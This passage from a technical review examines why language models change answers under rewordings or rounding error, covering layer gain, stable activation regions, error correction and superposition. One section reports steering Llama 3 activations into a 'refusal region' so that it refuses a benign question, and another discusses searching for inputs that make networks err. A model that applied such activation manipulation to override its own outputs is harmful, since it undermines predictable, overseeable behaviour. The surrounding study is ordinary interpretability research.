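| Model | Layers compared | AUROC, margin alone | AUROC, margin, distance and gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 52 and 54 of 64 | 0.869 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38 and 45 of 60 | 0.787 | 0.910 |

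These figures come from questions and types of rewording that weren't used to fit the score. However, the layers were chosen after the same data had been examined, which probably makes the results somewhat too good. On a different set of questions, about logical reasoning, the score for Qwen reached 0.926 and the margin alone reached 0.956, but that test included only 15 failures.

Comparing rewordings of the same question gives better evidence that growth matters. For 92 questions, Qwen failed on some rewordings and succeeded on others. When a failed rewording was paired with a successful one from the same question, the failed one had the larger gain in 78% of pairs and the larger distance at layer 52 in 68%. The original margin can't explain this, because it is the same for both rewordings in a pair.

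In many of the failures, the model had clearly favored the correct answer before the rewording. Hu and colleagues used the score to search for risky rewordings of 241 new questions, then checked the model's answers. For rewordings that led to a wrong answer, the original margin averaged 6.1, equivalent to a split of 99.8% to 0.2% between the correct answer and its strongest rival. The gain averaged 1.80 for these rewordings and 1.58 for those that left the answer correct, so the difference between two prompts commonly grew in these layers without making the answer wrong. These averages come from a search for extreme cases and may not hold for ordinary rewordings.

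### The direction of the difference

A gain describes only the length of a difference. To see what it leaves out, Hu and colleagues split the difference at the later layer into a part along its original direction and a part at right angles to it:

Δh(later) = (1 + q) · Δh(earlier) + r

Here q is the relative change along the original direction, and r is the new sideways part. If ρ is the length of r divided by the length of the earlier difference, Pythagoras' theorem gives

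gain² = (1 + q)² + ρ²

Suppose a difference starts with length 10. The layers shrink it to 8 along its original direction and add a perpendicular part of length 9. The new length is √(64 + 81), or about 12, so the gain is 1.2. The perpendicular part can point in thousands of directions without changing the gain, but some of these directions raise the correct answer's margin and others lower it.

Between layers 52 and 54 of Qwen, the squared gain was on average 0.44 higher for failed rewordings than for successful ones. The sideways part accounted for about 87% of that gap. But between layers 54 and 56, the sideways part was slightly smaller for failed rewordings. So the changes caused by failed rewordings did not grow more than those caused by successful ones in every layer up to the output.

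Hu and colleagues then took 72 failed rewordings and moved the last position's vector at layer 54 halfway back toward its value for the original wording. This repaired 51% of the answers, while random moves of the same length repaired 3%.

Moving a vector back toward its original value also shortens the difference, so this test doesn't fully separate length from direction. Another experiment kept q and ρ fixed and changed only the direction of the sideways part. The new direction came from another rewording of the same question that had the opposite outcome. Using a direction from a successful rewording repaired 33 of 44 failures (75%), compared with about 39% for random directions. Using one from a failed rewording broke 34% of correct answers, compared with about 1% for random directions. The distance and the gain were unchanged, so the direction must account for these effects.

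An experiment on Gemma shows that shrinking a difference doesn't necessarily repair the answer. Hu and colleagues changed the last position's vector at layer 38, using corrections taken from other questions and other types of rewording. For each correction, they also built a mirror image that moved the vector equally far and left it equally close to its original value. In 38 of 48 cases, the mirror images reduced the distance at layer 45 more than the real corrections did on average. But on failed rewordings, the mirror images repaired the answer in 3 of 96 trials, and the real corrections in 5 of 96.

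They also looked for a single component that carries the harmful direction. In an early test, they restored the output of one attention or MLP block in Qwen to its value for the original wording. This reduced the distance at layer 54 by about 10% but had no clear benefit on average across all rewordings. One reason is that some rewordings raise the correct answer's margin, and restoring the original value undoes that improvement.

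Hu and colleagues therefore changed the rule and chose the component only by its effect on failures. The new rule selected the attention output at layer 54, and they fixed this choice before testing it on 250 new questions. Restoring that output repaired 13 of 27 failures, while 108 random changes of matched size, four per failure, repaired none. Because they revised the rule after a negative result, this supports only a narrow claim about failures. The 27 failures also came from only 21 questions.

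Which direction is harmful depends on details of the prompt unrelated to the rewording. Hu and colleagues presented the same questions with the answer options in four different orders. Among questions that Qwen answered correctly in every order with the original wording, 32 rewordings caused a failure in at least one order. Of these, 28 caused a failure in only one order, and none did in all four. The harmful rewordings therefore usually broke the answer only in combination with a particular order.

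Counting each order separately, there were 37 failures, and restoring the attention output from the original wording in the same order repaired 16 of them. Corrections from other questions with the same correct letter worked in only 10 of 148 attempts, so the effect was more than a general push toward that letter. When Hu and colleagues instead used the attention output from a different order, the model picked that order's correct letter in 400 of 1,614 cases, compared with 8 without the intervention. However, these replacements typically changed the attention output about five times as much as the same-order ones.

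### Changing one vector or the whole prompt

Replacing one vector isn't the same as rewording a prompt, because a rewording changes the vectors at many positions. Hu and colleagues measured the gap on 601 pairs of original and reworded logical reasoning questions. They ran Qwen on the original wording, replaced the last position's vector at layer 54 with the one from the rewording, and recorded how the correct answer's margin changed. They then compared this with the full effect of the rewording, which one can write as

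full change = linear estimate + (replacement − linear estimate) + (full change − replacement)

The first bracket is the error of the linear approximation, and the second is everything that the replaced vector leaves out. The average sizes, ignoring signs, were:

| Quantity | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Full change from the rewording | 1.15 |
| Change from replacing one vector | 0.90 |
| Error of the linear estimate for the replacement | 0.18 |
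| Gap between the full change and the replacement | 0.39 |

The linear estimate is fairly accurate here, perhaps because only ten layers remain, compared with 32 in the earlier test. Averaging the gradient along the path between the two vectors reduced the estimate's error to 0.13. Adding a linear estimate from layer 54 to the risk score raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 1.000 on this set, which had only 14 failures. But computing the estimate requires knowing the correct answer and running the model on the original wording as well.

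A better estimate cannot close the remaining gap of 0.39, about a third of the full change. The gap arises because the vectors at all the other positions still come from the original wording, and attention heads in the last ten layers still use them. Other positions can have a large influence within two layers. When Hu and colleagues replaced the last position's vector at layer 52 and let the network compute layer 54, the resulting difference was on average 48% away from the one the rewording produced.

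## Can rounding error alone change the output?

The experiments so far changed the prompt or the activations. Rounding allows a simpler comparison. Two runs can use the same text, parameters and rule for picking tokens but round differently, so any difference in their outputs must come from the arithmetic.

### Why the order of addition matters

A computer stores each activation with a limited number of binary digits and rounds off whatever doesn't fit. Language models commonly run in one of two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the relative rounding error as about 0.0039 for BF16 and 0.00049 for FP16. The 32-bit format FP32 is far more exact. Since the error is relative, the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow:

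| Format | Binary digits after the first | Relative error | Gap between neighbours from 16 to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0039 | 0.125 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.00049 | 0.016 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000006 | 0.000002 |

Logits of 20.03 and 20.05 therefore both become 20 in BF16, while FP16 keeps them apart.

Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, where the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. But if the computer starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, the result rounds back to 1 each time, and the total is 1.

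A language model computes sums with thousands of terms in its matrix multiplications, attention and normalisation. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and that its software divides up these sums differently depending on the batch size. The software may split a sum between several processor cores and then add the partial results when there are few requests, but do the whole sum on a single core when there are many. The number of other people using a service can therefore change the last digits of someone's logits, as can the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs).

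Most of these additions happen in FP32. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, examined the machine instructions and found that most operations round to 16 bits only when they output their result. This final rounding caused nearly all of the error in most operations. The order of addition still matters because a tiny difference in FP32 can put two results on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. In BF16, for instance, 1.003906 rounds to 1 and 1.003907 rounds to 1.0078.

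Yuan and colleagues attribute the changes in the order of operations to the timing of parallel threads. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines, disputes this. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same result every time, and a normal run of a language model contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. According to the post, the changes come from varying batch sizes instead.

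To test this, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times, using greedy decoding. The model gave 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 responses, but 992 then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that kept the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. This is strong evidence for the batch-size explanation, at least on a single type of hardware.

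### How much the answers differ

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under 12 settings, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They used greedy decoding throughout. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the standard deviations across the settings were:

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Answer length, BF16 (tokens) |
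|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 119 |

The first two are reasoning models and could write up to 32,768 tokens, while the other two could write only 2,048, which partly explains the large difference in the last column. The variation in accuracy also looks larger than it is because each problem is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was at most 1.6 points for any model.

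Individual answers changed far more often than one would guess from these averages. In BF16, over 90% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to the 500 problems contained at least one difference between settings, compared with 2.2% in FP32. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one setting, but under another it gave each about 46.65%, with "have" just ahead. The gap between their logits had fallen from 0.125 to almost nothing. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in one logit may account for the whole change.

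A small chance of a different token at each step is enough to make most long answers differ. *MarginGate* (2026) compared runs of five open models at different batch sizes, counting only the steps before the texts diverged. Changing the batch size altered the chosen token at 0.3% to 1.3% of these steps. If every step had an independent 0.5% chance of such a change, fewer than 1% of 1,000-token answers would stay the same.

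In practice, flips are spread less evenly across answers. Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 on school mathematics problems and on harder problems with answers about three times as long. The share of answers that differed was nearly the same for both sets. For TinyLlama it was 59% on the school problems and 56% on the harder ones, and for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters it was 69% and 70%. Some answers probably contain few near ties between tokens, however long they are.

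Rounding error can change a model's text without changing whether its answer is correct. When Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write short programs, 74% of the programs differed between BF16 and FP16, but 97.6% of the pairs either both passed their tests or both failed. On the school mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy was 27% in one format and 28% in the other, but 19 of its 100 answers changed between right and wrong.

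### When rounding flips a token

Whether a token flips depends on how much the rounding error in its logit differs from the error in its rival's. Let z(1) be the leading token's logit in one run, z(j) that of a rival, and Δz the amount by which each logit differs in the other run. Du and colleagues show that the leading token changes if and only if, for at least one rival j,

Δz(j) − Δz(1) > z(1) − z(j)

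assuming neither run has an exact tie for first place. A rival has to gain more on the leader than the leader's original advantage. If the logits are 5.00 and 4.98, a fall of 0.01 in the first and a rise of 0.02 in the second are enough.

The condition follows from simple algebra, so it always holds, but applying it requires knowing the errors in all the logits. Du and colleagues therefore tested a simpler rule that considers only the top two tokens. It predicts a flip if the margin between them changes from one run to the other by more than the smaller of the two margins. The rule was right on 88% of the steps tested for TinyLlama and 89% for Qwen2.5-3B. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right on 63% and 55%, respectively.

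If no third token interferes, the rule's mistakes are mostly false alarms. The rule predicts a swap whenever the margin between two tokens changes by more than its original size. A real swap changes the margin by its old size plus its new size, so the rule always predicts it. But the rule also predicts a swap when the margin grows from 0.01 to 0.03, because the change is larger than 0.01, even though the tokens keep their order.

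Whether the output changed depended much more on the margin between the top two tokens than on the amount of rounding error inside the network. Where TinyLlama's outputs first differed, the average distance between the two final vectors was 1.00, compared with 1.05 at steps where the outputs agreed. The average margin was 0.015 (a split of 50.4% to 49.6% between the top two tokens) where the outputs first differed and 3.93 (98% to 2%) where they agreed. In about half of the cases where they differed, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16.

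An experiment by Du and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They recomputed the final multiplication by W in FP32 whenever the margin was below 0.001, which affected only about 1% of steps. This raised the share of identical outputs from 41% to 63%. Recomputing at every step raised it only to 60%, apparently because it introduced new differences at steps where the two runs already agreed.

Zhu and colleagues found that answers to medical questions flip much more often once the error in the final vector passes a threshold. This is compatible with Du and colleagues' result. When the errors are of similar size, the margin decides which tokens flip, but larger errors can overcome larger margins. When Du and colleagues used a coarser 8-bit format for the final multiplication, the median margin at the first flip rose from zero to 0.06 in TinyLlama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B.

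### Is this chaos?

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied much smaller changes. They moved the input embeddings of Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b a distance ε in a chosen direction, mostly in FP32, and measured the gain, which is the size of the resulting change in the network's final vector relative to ε. They distinguish three regimes by the size of the move. The smallest moves, below roughly 10⁻¹⁰ for the prompt they examined most closely, are lost in rounding and leave the output identical to the last bit. Somewhat larger moves do change the output, but rounding errors dominate the effect, and the gain is about the same in every direction. With moves as large as 0.1, the gain depends on direction roughly as expected from the Jacobian.

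When Islam and colleagues increased ε in tiny steps, the output stayed constant over long stretches and occasionally jumped. The median change in output per unit of input was zero, while the mean for Llama was in the millions. The mean was that large only because the steps were so small. For example, a jump of 0.0001 over a step of 10⁻¹¹ is a change of ten million per unit of input. On one of the two sets of prompts, Llama's final vector drifted by only about 0.0001, and the average and lowest margins were the same to four decimal places.

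Such jumps can still change which token ranks first when the top two are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues took the prompt "The capital of France is" and adjusted its embeddings until the top two tokens had almost equal logits. They then recorded which token ranked first at each point of a fine grid around that input. About 16% of neighbouring grid points had different top tokens, and the grid contained roughly 800 separate regions. The unmodified prompt should have a clear top token, so this experiment doesn't show how often near ties occur.

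A network has too few layers to be chaotic in the strict sense, so "chaos" is a misleading word for this. In exact arithmetic, a dense network's gain would settle at a finite value as the change to the input shrank. The router in gpt-oss-20b can add true jumps. Islam and colleagues' results show a finite value beneath the rounding noise. For the France prompt, the Jacobian's largest gain was 615. A single FP32 measurement gave more than 900, but averaging 100 runs with slight random noise gave about 600.

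Rounding error can matter more over a long text than in a single prediction, because each chosen token becomes part of the next input. For this reason, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) treats two texts as permanently diverged after their first differing token. The texts may still reach the same answer, as most of Qwen's programs did.

Islam and colleagues also say that Hahn proved that the condition numbers of transformers, a measure of their sensitivity, grow exponentially with the length of the input. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved something close to the opposite. If one input symbol other than the last changes, the final activation changes by at most

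Hᴸ · C²ᴸ · D / n

Here H is the number of attention heads per layer, L the number of layers, D the size of the change in the embedding, n the length of the input, and C a constant that depends on the parameters. For a given network, doubling the length halves the bound. The bound grows exponentially with the number of layers, which may be the source of the mistake. Hahn's result doesn't guarantee that a real model is insensitive to a change in one word of a long prompt, because C can be so large that the bound still allows large changes in the output at ordinary lengths.

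Islam and colleagues also go beyond their evidence when they conclude that rounding explains failure rates of 23% to 31% in systems where several language models work together. None of their experiments tested such a system.

### Rounding compared with rewording

Rounding error is too small to explain how rewording a prompt can reverse a confident prediction. Du and colleagues estimate that switching between BF16 and FP16 typically changes the difference between two of TinyLlama's logits by about 0.04. Hu and colleagues searched for rewordings of multiple-choice questions that would make Qwen3-32B answer incorrectly. Where they found one, the correct answer's margin before the rewording averaged 6.1, about 150 times as large. The two studies used different models, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

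In long answers, however, the effect of rounding can be mistaken for an effect of wording, just as random sampling can, because the batch size may determine which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen early on. Running the original prompt several times at different batch sizes would show how often the answer changes without any rewording. Using FP32 for both prompts would remove most of the problem.

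The constant stretches on Islam and colleagues' staircase also differ from the stable regions that networks learn in training. On a constant stretch, the computer rounds the change away, so the output stays the same. In a stable region, the change survives rounding but hardly affects the output. More precise arithmetic distinguishes the two. When Islam and colleagues switched to a 64-bit format, the constant behaviour moved to much smaller values of ε, whereas a stable region would remain even in exact arithmetic. Constant stretches also can't explain why a model ignores a changed word, because replacing a token moves its embedding by far more than 10⁻¹⁰.

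## Why do most small changes do nothing while a few flip the prediction?

Gradually moving an early activation from its value for one prompt to its value for another often leaves the output almost unchanged at first, then changes it abruptly, then leaves it almost unchanged again. Researchers call the stretches with little change stable regions or activation plateaus. They can cover much of the distance between the two activations, whereas the stretches of constant output that rounding produces are tiny.

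### From one prompt to another in small steps

The term "stable region" comes from *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), which followed up earlier experiments on GPT-2. One of its prompt pairs was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very". The most probable next token was "quiet" after the first prompt and "a" after the second.

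They ran both prompts through Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model with 24 layers, and recorded the vectors at the last position after the first layer, A and B. Then they ran the first prompt repeatedly, each time replacing A with

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. For each α they recorded F(α), the vector at the last position after the final layer, and calculated

relative distance = ‖F(α) − F(0)‖ / ‖F(1) − F(0)‖

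The curve was flat near both ends and jumped sharply between them. The difference between the logits of the top two predictions followed a similar curve, so the jump was a real change in what the model predicted.

The curve was nearly straight for prompts that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both activations lie in the same stable region. A straight line doesn't establish this, because dividing by the total distance removes information about how large that distance is. Untrained networks, which have no stable regions, also gave nearly straight lines.

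The evidence that training creates these regions is stronger. Janiak and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. The typical jump became steeper during training and was steeper in larger models. In OLMo, the 1-billion-parameter version stopped sharpening earlier than the 7-billion-parameter version.

The regions are also much larger than the behaviour of single neurons would suggest. In the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates had opposite signs at the two ends of the path, yet the output typically jumped only once. Most of these switches must therefore have no visible effect on the output, either because the gates contribute little or because their effects cancel.

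Janiak and colleagues note two exceptions. In larger Qwen2 models, the curves for similar and dissimilar prompts were less distinct from each other, perhaps because more capable models make more precise predictions even for similar prompts. Google's Gemma models didn't show the pattern that the researchers had seen in several other model families.

They also suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning, but a simpler explanation may be that the regions separate final tokens more than meanings. In their own data, the random pairs with the flattest slopes consistently shared a final token. One such pair ended in "And when the" and "how much I am in the", which have little else in common. After a single layer, the vector at a position probably still depends mostly on the token there.

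### How the layers build a flat region

In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) repeated the experiment in GPT-2 Large and recorded the activations after every layer. Each layer made the flat parts flatter and the jump sharper. The number of layers between the altered vector and the point of measurement mattered most.

A made-up rule shows how this can happen. Let t be the relative position between the two end points, and suppose every layer replaces t with 3t² − 2t³. This function is flat at 0 and 1 and has a slope of 1.5 in the middle:

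| Starting position | After 2 layers | After 4 layers | After 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same layers erase a difference of 0.20 near the end point and turn a difference of 0.04 in the middle into one of 0.80. So whether a network enlarges or removes a change can depend almost entirely on where the change starts.

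Shinkle and Heimersheim looked for the responsible component by freezing the outputs of either the attention blocks or the MLPs at their average over all the steps. Freezing attention made little difference, while freezing the MLPs removed the flat regions completely. The MLPs' Jacobians were also largest at the jump. A version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm gave almost the same curves, so normalisation isn't needed to produce them.

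Attention still matters for ordinary edits. When someone edits an earlier word, an attention head must carry the change to the last position. No head had to do this in the experiment, which altered only the vector at the last position.

### Error correction

Superposition offers a reason for a network to learn flat regions. Features share directions, so reading off the strength of feature j gives

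reading(j) = x(j) + Σ x(i) · (W(i)·W(j))

where the sum runs over all the other active features and every direction W has length 1. The second term is interference. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 1/64 in size. If 100 other features are active with strength 1 and their contributions have random signs, the interference is typically about √100/64, or 0.16.

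A network can remove interference of this size with a threshold. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe how neurons can do this with negative biases, constants that lower a neuron's input. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, reading − 0.5) outputs 0 for any reading up to 0.5, including a stray reading of 0.16, so small changes within that range have no effect. A real feature of strength 1 still produces an output of 0.5. Later layers then receive inputs with less interference.

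If networks correct errors in this way, they should respond more to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They didn't know the models' true features, so they built candidate directions from matched prompts. For example, the gender direction is the average difference between activations for sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". They built 33 such directions, for concepts including wealth, tense and various languages.

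They then rotated an activation a towards a direction d, at right angles to it, without changing its length:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d

They usually did this after an early layer and measured the response near the end of the network. They marked the edge of the flat region at the angle where the response passed a fixed threshold. They did find flat regions in Gemma 2 9B, so the exception that Janiak and colleagues found may depend on the method or the version of the model.

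For each pair of directions, they tried many mixtures and fitted the curve

(u/u₀)^p + (v/v₀)^p = 1

Here u and v are the amounts of rotation towards the two directions at the edge of the region, measured by the sine of the angle. The constants u₀ and v₀ are the amounts needed to reach the edge by rotating towards each direction alone. If p is 2 and the directions are equally sensitive, the edge is a circle, and an even mixture needs the same total rotation as either direction alone. If p is larger, the edge bulges outward and the mixture needs more rotation.

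One can work out how much stronger. In an even mixture with total push s, u and v are both s/√2. Setting u₀ = v₀ gives

s/u₀ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

With p = 2.4, this is 1.06. So if either direction alone reaches the edge at 30 degrees, where the sine is 0.50, the mixture reaches it at about 32 degrees, where the sine is 0.53. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
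|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts from matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| Directions chosen for their large effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Differences between random pairs of activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features. The median for the concept directions was 2.30, which corresponds to 4.6%.

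The most informative comparison is with the differences between random pairs of activations, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built in the same way as the concept directions, except that the paired texts had no concept in common. The exponent also fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2 as they rotated concept directions towards random ones. For concept directions, it stayed above 2 in all six models and when they changed the layers, the threshold and the measure of response. This is good evidence that language models respond differently to concept directions than to mixtures of them.

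Flat regions are much weaker evidence for error correction in superposition, because they should appear in any network whose correct output doesn't depend on small variations, whether or not its features overlap. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention that real activations may lie on a curved surface, and the layers might just push stray activations back onto it. In unpublished preliminary tests, they searched for directions with a high exponent and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

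The argument from the exponent does rule out a simple response with p = 2, which depends on a weighted sum of squares and so can single out at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. A network with more features than dimensions would need a different kind of response to favour all of its features. In a toy model with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the true features but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions moderately misaligned with them. The exponent for true features in language models may therefore be higher than the measured one, though the toy model is too unlike a language model to be used to estimate how large the true exponent is.

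Even an exponent of 3.4 would mean an extra push of only 15%. Sensitivity varies far more between single directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that some directions changed the output up to 70 times as much as others, measured by KL divergence. For most edits, the direction of the change probably matters much more than whether it is a pure feature or a mixture.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, also found differences between directions. They pushed activations in small, equal steps and noted where the output changed fastest. This took 41 steps on average towards another prompt's activation and 52 towards a random point with the same overall statistics. The two distributions overlapped considerably, with standard deviations of about 10 steps. The flat regions were also larger around real activations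 than around random ones or ones assembled from a sparse autoencoder's features.

### Layers that undo each other's work

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for correction in networks processing normal text by comparing what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, a layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Two unrelated random vectors of 4,096 entries typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

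The later layer responds directly to the earlier one. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output sometimes pointed in that contribution's direction, partly making up for the loss. In one OLMo model, the opposition was absent early in pre-training and appeared about a fifth of the way through.

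Patrawala and colleagues used the Jacobian to see which parts of a layer's contribution the next layer undid. Among the strongest parts, many had a response near −1 and another group had one near 0.5. If a change has length 1, a response of −1 cancels it along its original direction, while a response of 0.5 increases it to 1.5. A single layer can therefore cancel one change and magnify another of the same size. They suggest that layers add several candidate features and that the next layer removes the unsuitable ones, but they didn't test this directly.

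This opposition can't be the general cause of flat regions. Patrawala and colleagues didn't find it in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, yet Janiak and colleagues saw stable regions in both families.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) traced an artificial change, a fixed vector added to the residual stream, through the layers. The difference between the disturbed and normal streams shrinks roughly exponentially along that vector, and the disturbed stream turns back towards its normal direction. The paper gives this as one reason why additions in late layers fail to influence the output. But a late addition has fewer layers left in which to shrink, so shrinkage alone would make late additions more effective.

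Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, examined the boundaries between regions. They moved along a circle through two activations and measured how quickly the output of a few layers changed at each point. They usually found a barrier, a zone of rapid change, between two activations from real text, but usually not between two synthetic activations with similar statistics. Barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of at least 0.94 in every model tested.

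Crossing a barrier can change what the model writes. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from helpful replies lay in different regions. Finlayson and colleagues moved the activation at the first position of a reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal region, and the model refused to answer. Although they changed only that position, the activations at later positions mostly fell in the refusal region too.

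They also shifted activations for English text towards Chinese and checked whether the next token was Chinese. On general web text, the best fixed strength produced Chinese tokens 74.8% of the time. Adjusting the strength for each token to land the activation in the middle of the neighbouring region raised this to 77.9%. On Wikipedia text, the gain was only one percentage point. The test supports the idea that the regions matter, but part of the gain may come from adjusting the strength for each token rather than from targeting the regions.

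### Why reworded prompts can still drift apart

Flat regions can exist even though Liu and Chu found that the distance between prompts with the same meaning grows through the layers. A large distance has little effect on the output if most of it lies in directions that hardly change the margin.

"Flat" is also relative to the size of the jump. If a margin falls from 5 to −5 along the path from one prompt to another, and the first flat part accounts for 3% of that drop, the margin falls by 0.3 before the jump. That hardly affects a confident prediction, but it would flip an answer whose margin started at 0.2. So a near tie can flip without leaving its region, while reversing a confident prediction takes a much larger change, such as the jump at a boundary.

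The experiments on stable regions also changed much less inside the network than a new prompt does. Janiak and colleagues replaced the vector at only one position, after the first layer. In the "was very" and "was in" example, changing only one position was enough for the last step to reproduce the second prompt exactly, because all the earlier words were the same. With unrelated prompts, however, the attention heads still took information from the rest of the first prompt. A rewording alters many positions, and the heads can carry those differences to the last position in every later layer.

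Replacing a token, such as "milk" with "cake", moves the vector at that position from one end of the path to the other in one step, across any boundary between them. The flat regions can't protect that position from so large a change. They are more likely to help at later positions, where attention may add only a small difference to a vector that is otherwise unchanged.

Harmless edits therefore plausibly leave the important activations inside their regions, while damaging ones push some of them across a boundary. None of these experiments tested this on real rewordings. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those for the same token in slightly different contexts. Many small edits produce such activations.

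### Inputs chosen to cause errors

A threshold that removes random interference may fail when someone chooses the interference. In the earlier example, 100 stray contributions of 1/64 with random signs added up to about 0.16, well below the threshold of 0.5. If they all had the same sign, they would add up to 1.56, more than a real feature of strength 1. Researchers have long known that a program can search for small changes that make a network err, and in several recent studies they have examined whether superposition is why such changes exist.

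Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to such changes, and training the networks to resist the changes reduced superposition. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), vulnerability in toy models more than triples as superposition forms. The arrangement of the features matters as well as their number, since vulnerability dropped when the features formed opposite pairs.

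*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) predicted which input changes would harm toy networks from the overlaps between the networks' features. The predicted changes closely matched those found by a search. When a network had enough dimensions to keep all the features apart, 1,000 attempts to cause an error failed.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. With ten classes and two dimensions in that layer, the overlaps between the classes predicted the side effects of a harmful change well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. The classifiers could still be attacked with the wider layer, so they conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The survey adds that the results for deep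 networks are correlations with the overlaps in the output layer, and don't come from features identified inside the network.

Real networks don't always lose superposition when they become more robust. Gorton and Lewis found that a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct activations more accurately in robust versions of ResNet-18, a common image network, and took this as a sign of less superposition. But Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the number of features in several kinds of image network and found that robustness training could raise or lower it. The number rose in tasks with two classes, at most doubling, and fell by up to 60% in tasks with ten classes, though wide networks could gain features even with ten.

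The two results may be compatible. Gorton and Lewis used networks trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, and Bereska and colleagues found that harder tasks favour a reduction in superposition. The studies also measured superposition differently. Still, the increases are evidence against the simple view that a network becomes robust by reducing superposition.

These tests mostly concern toy networks and image classifiers, whose inputs a program can adjust by any amount. Text changes only in whole tokens, so it is harder to make many small contributions line up. An ordinary typo or rewording isn't chosen to make them line up, so its interference should usually be closer to 0.16 than to 1.56. Superposition may explain why rare, carefully selected inputs can change a prediction so much, but it doesn't by itself explain why an everyday edit sometimes reverses a confident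 one.

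## Which internal mechanisms gain or lose when the wording changes?

A network usually computes several candidate answers to a prompt at once. Some attention heads and MLPs may raise the logit of the correct answer while others raise the logit of a related fact, a familiar phrase or a refusal. New wording can increase the contribution of one mechanism and reduce that of another, which may change the answer even though each mechanism still works as it did before.

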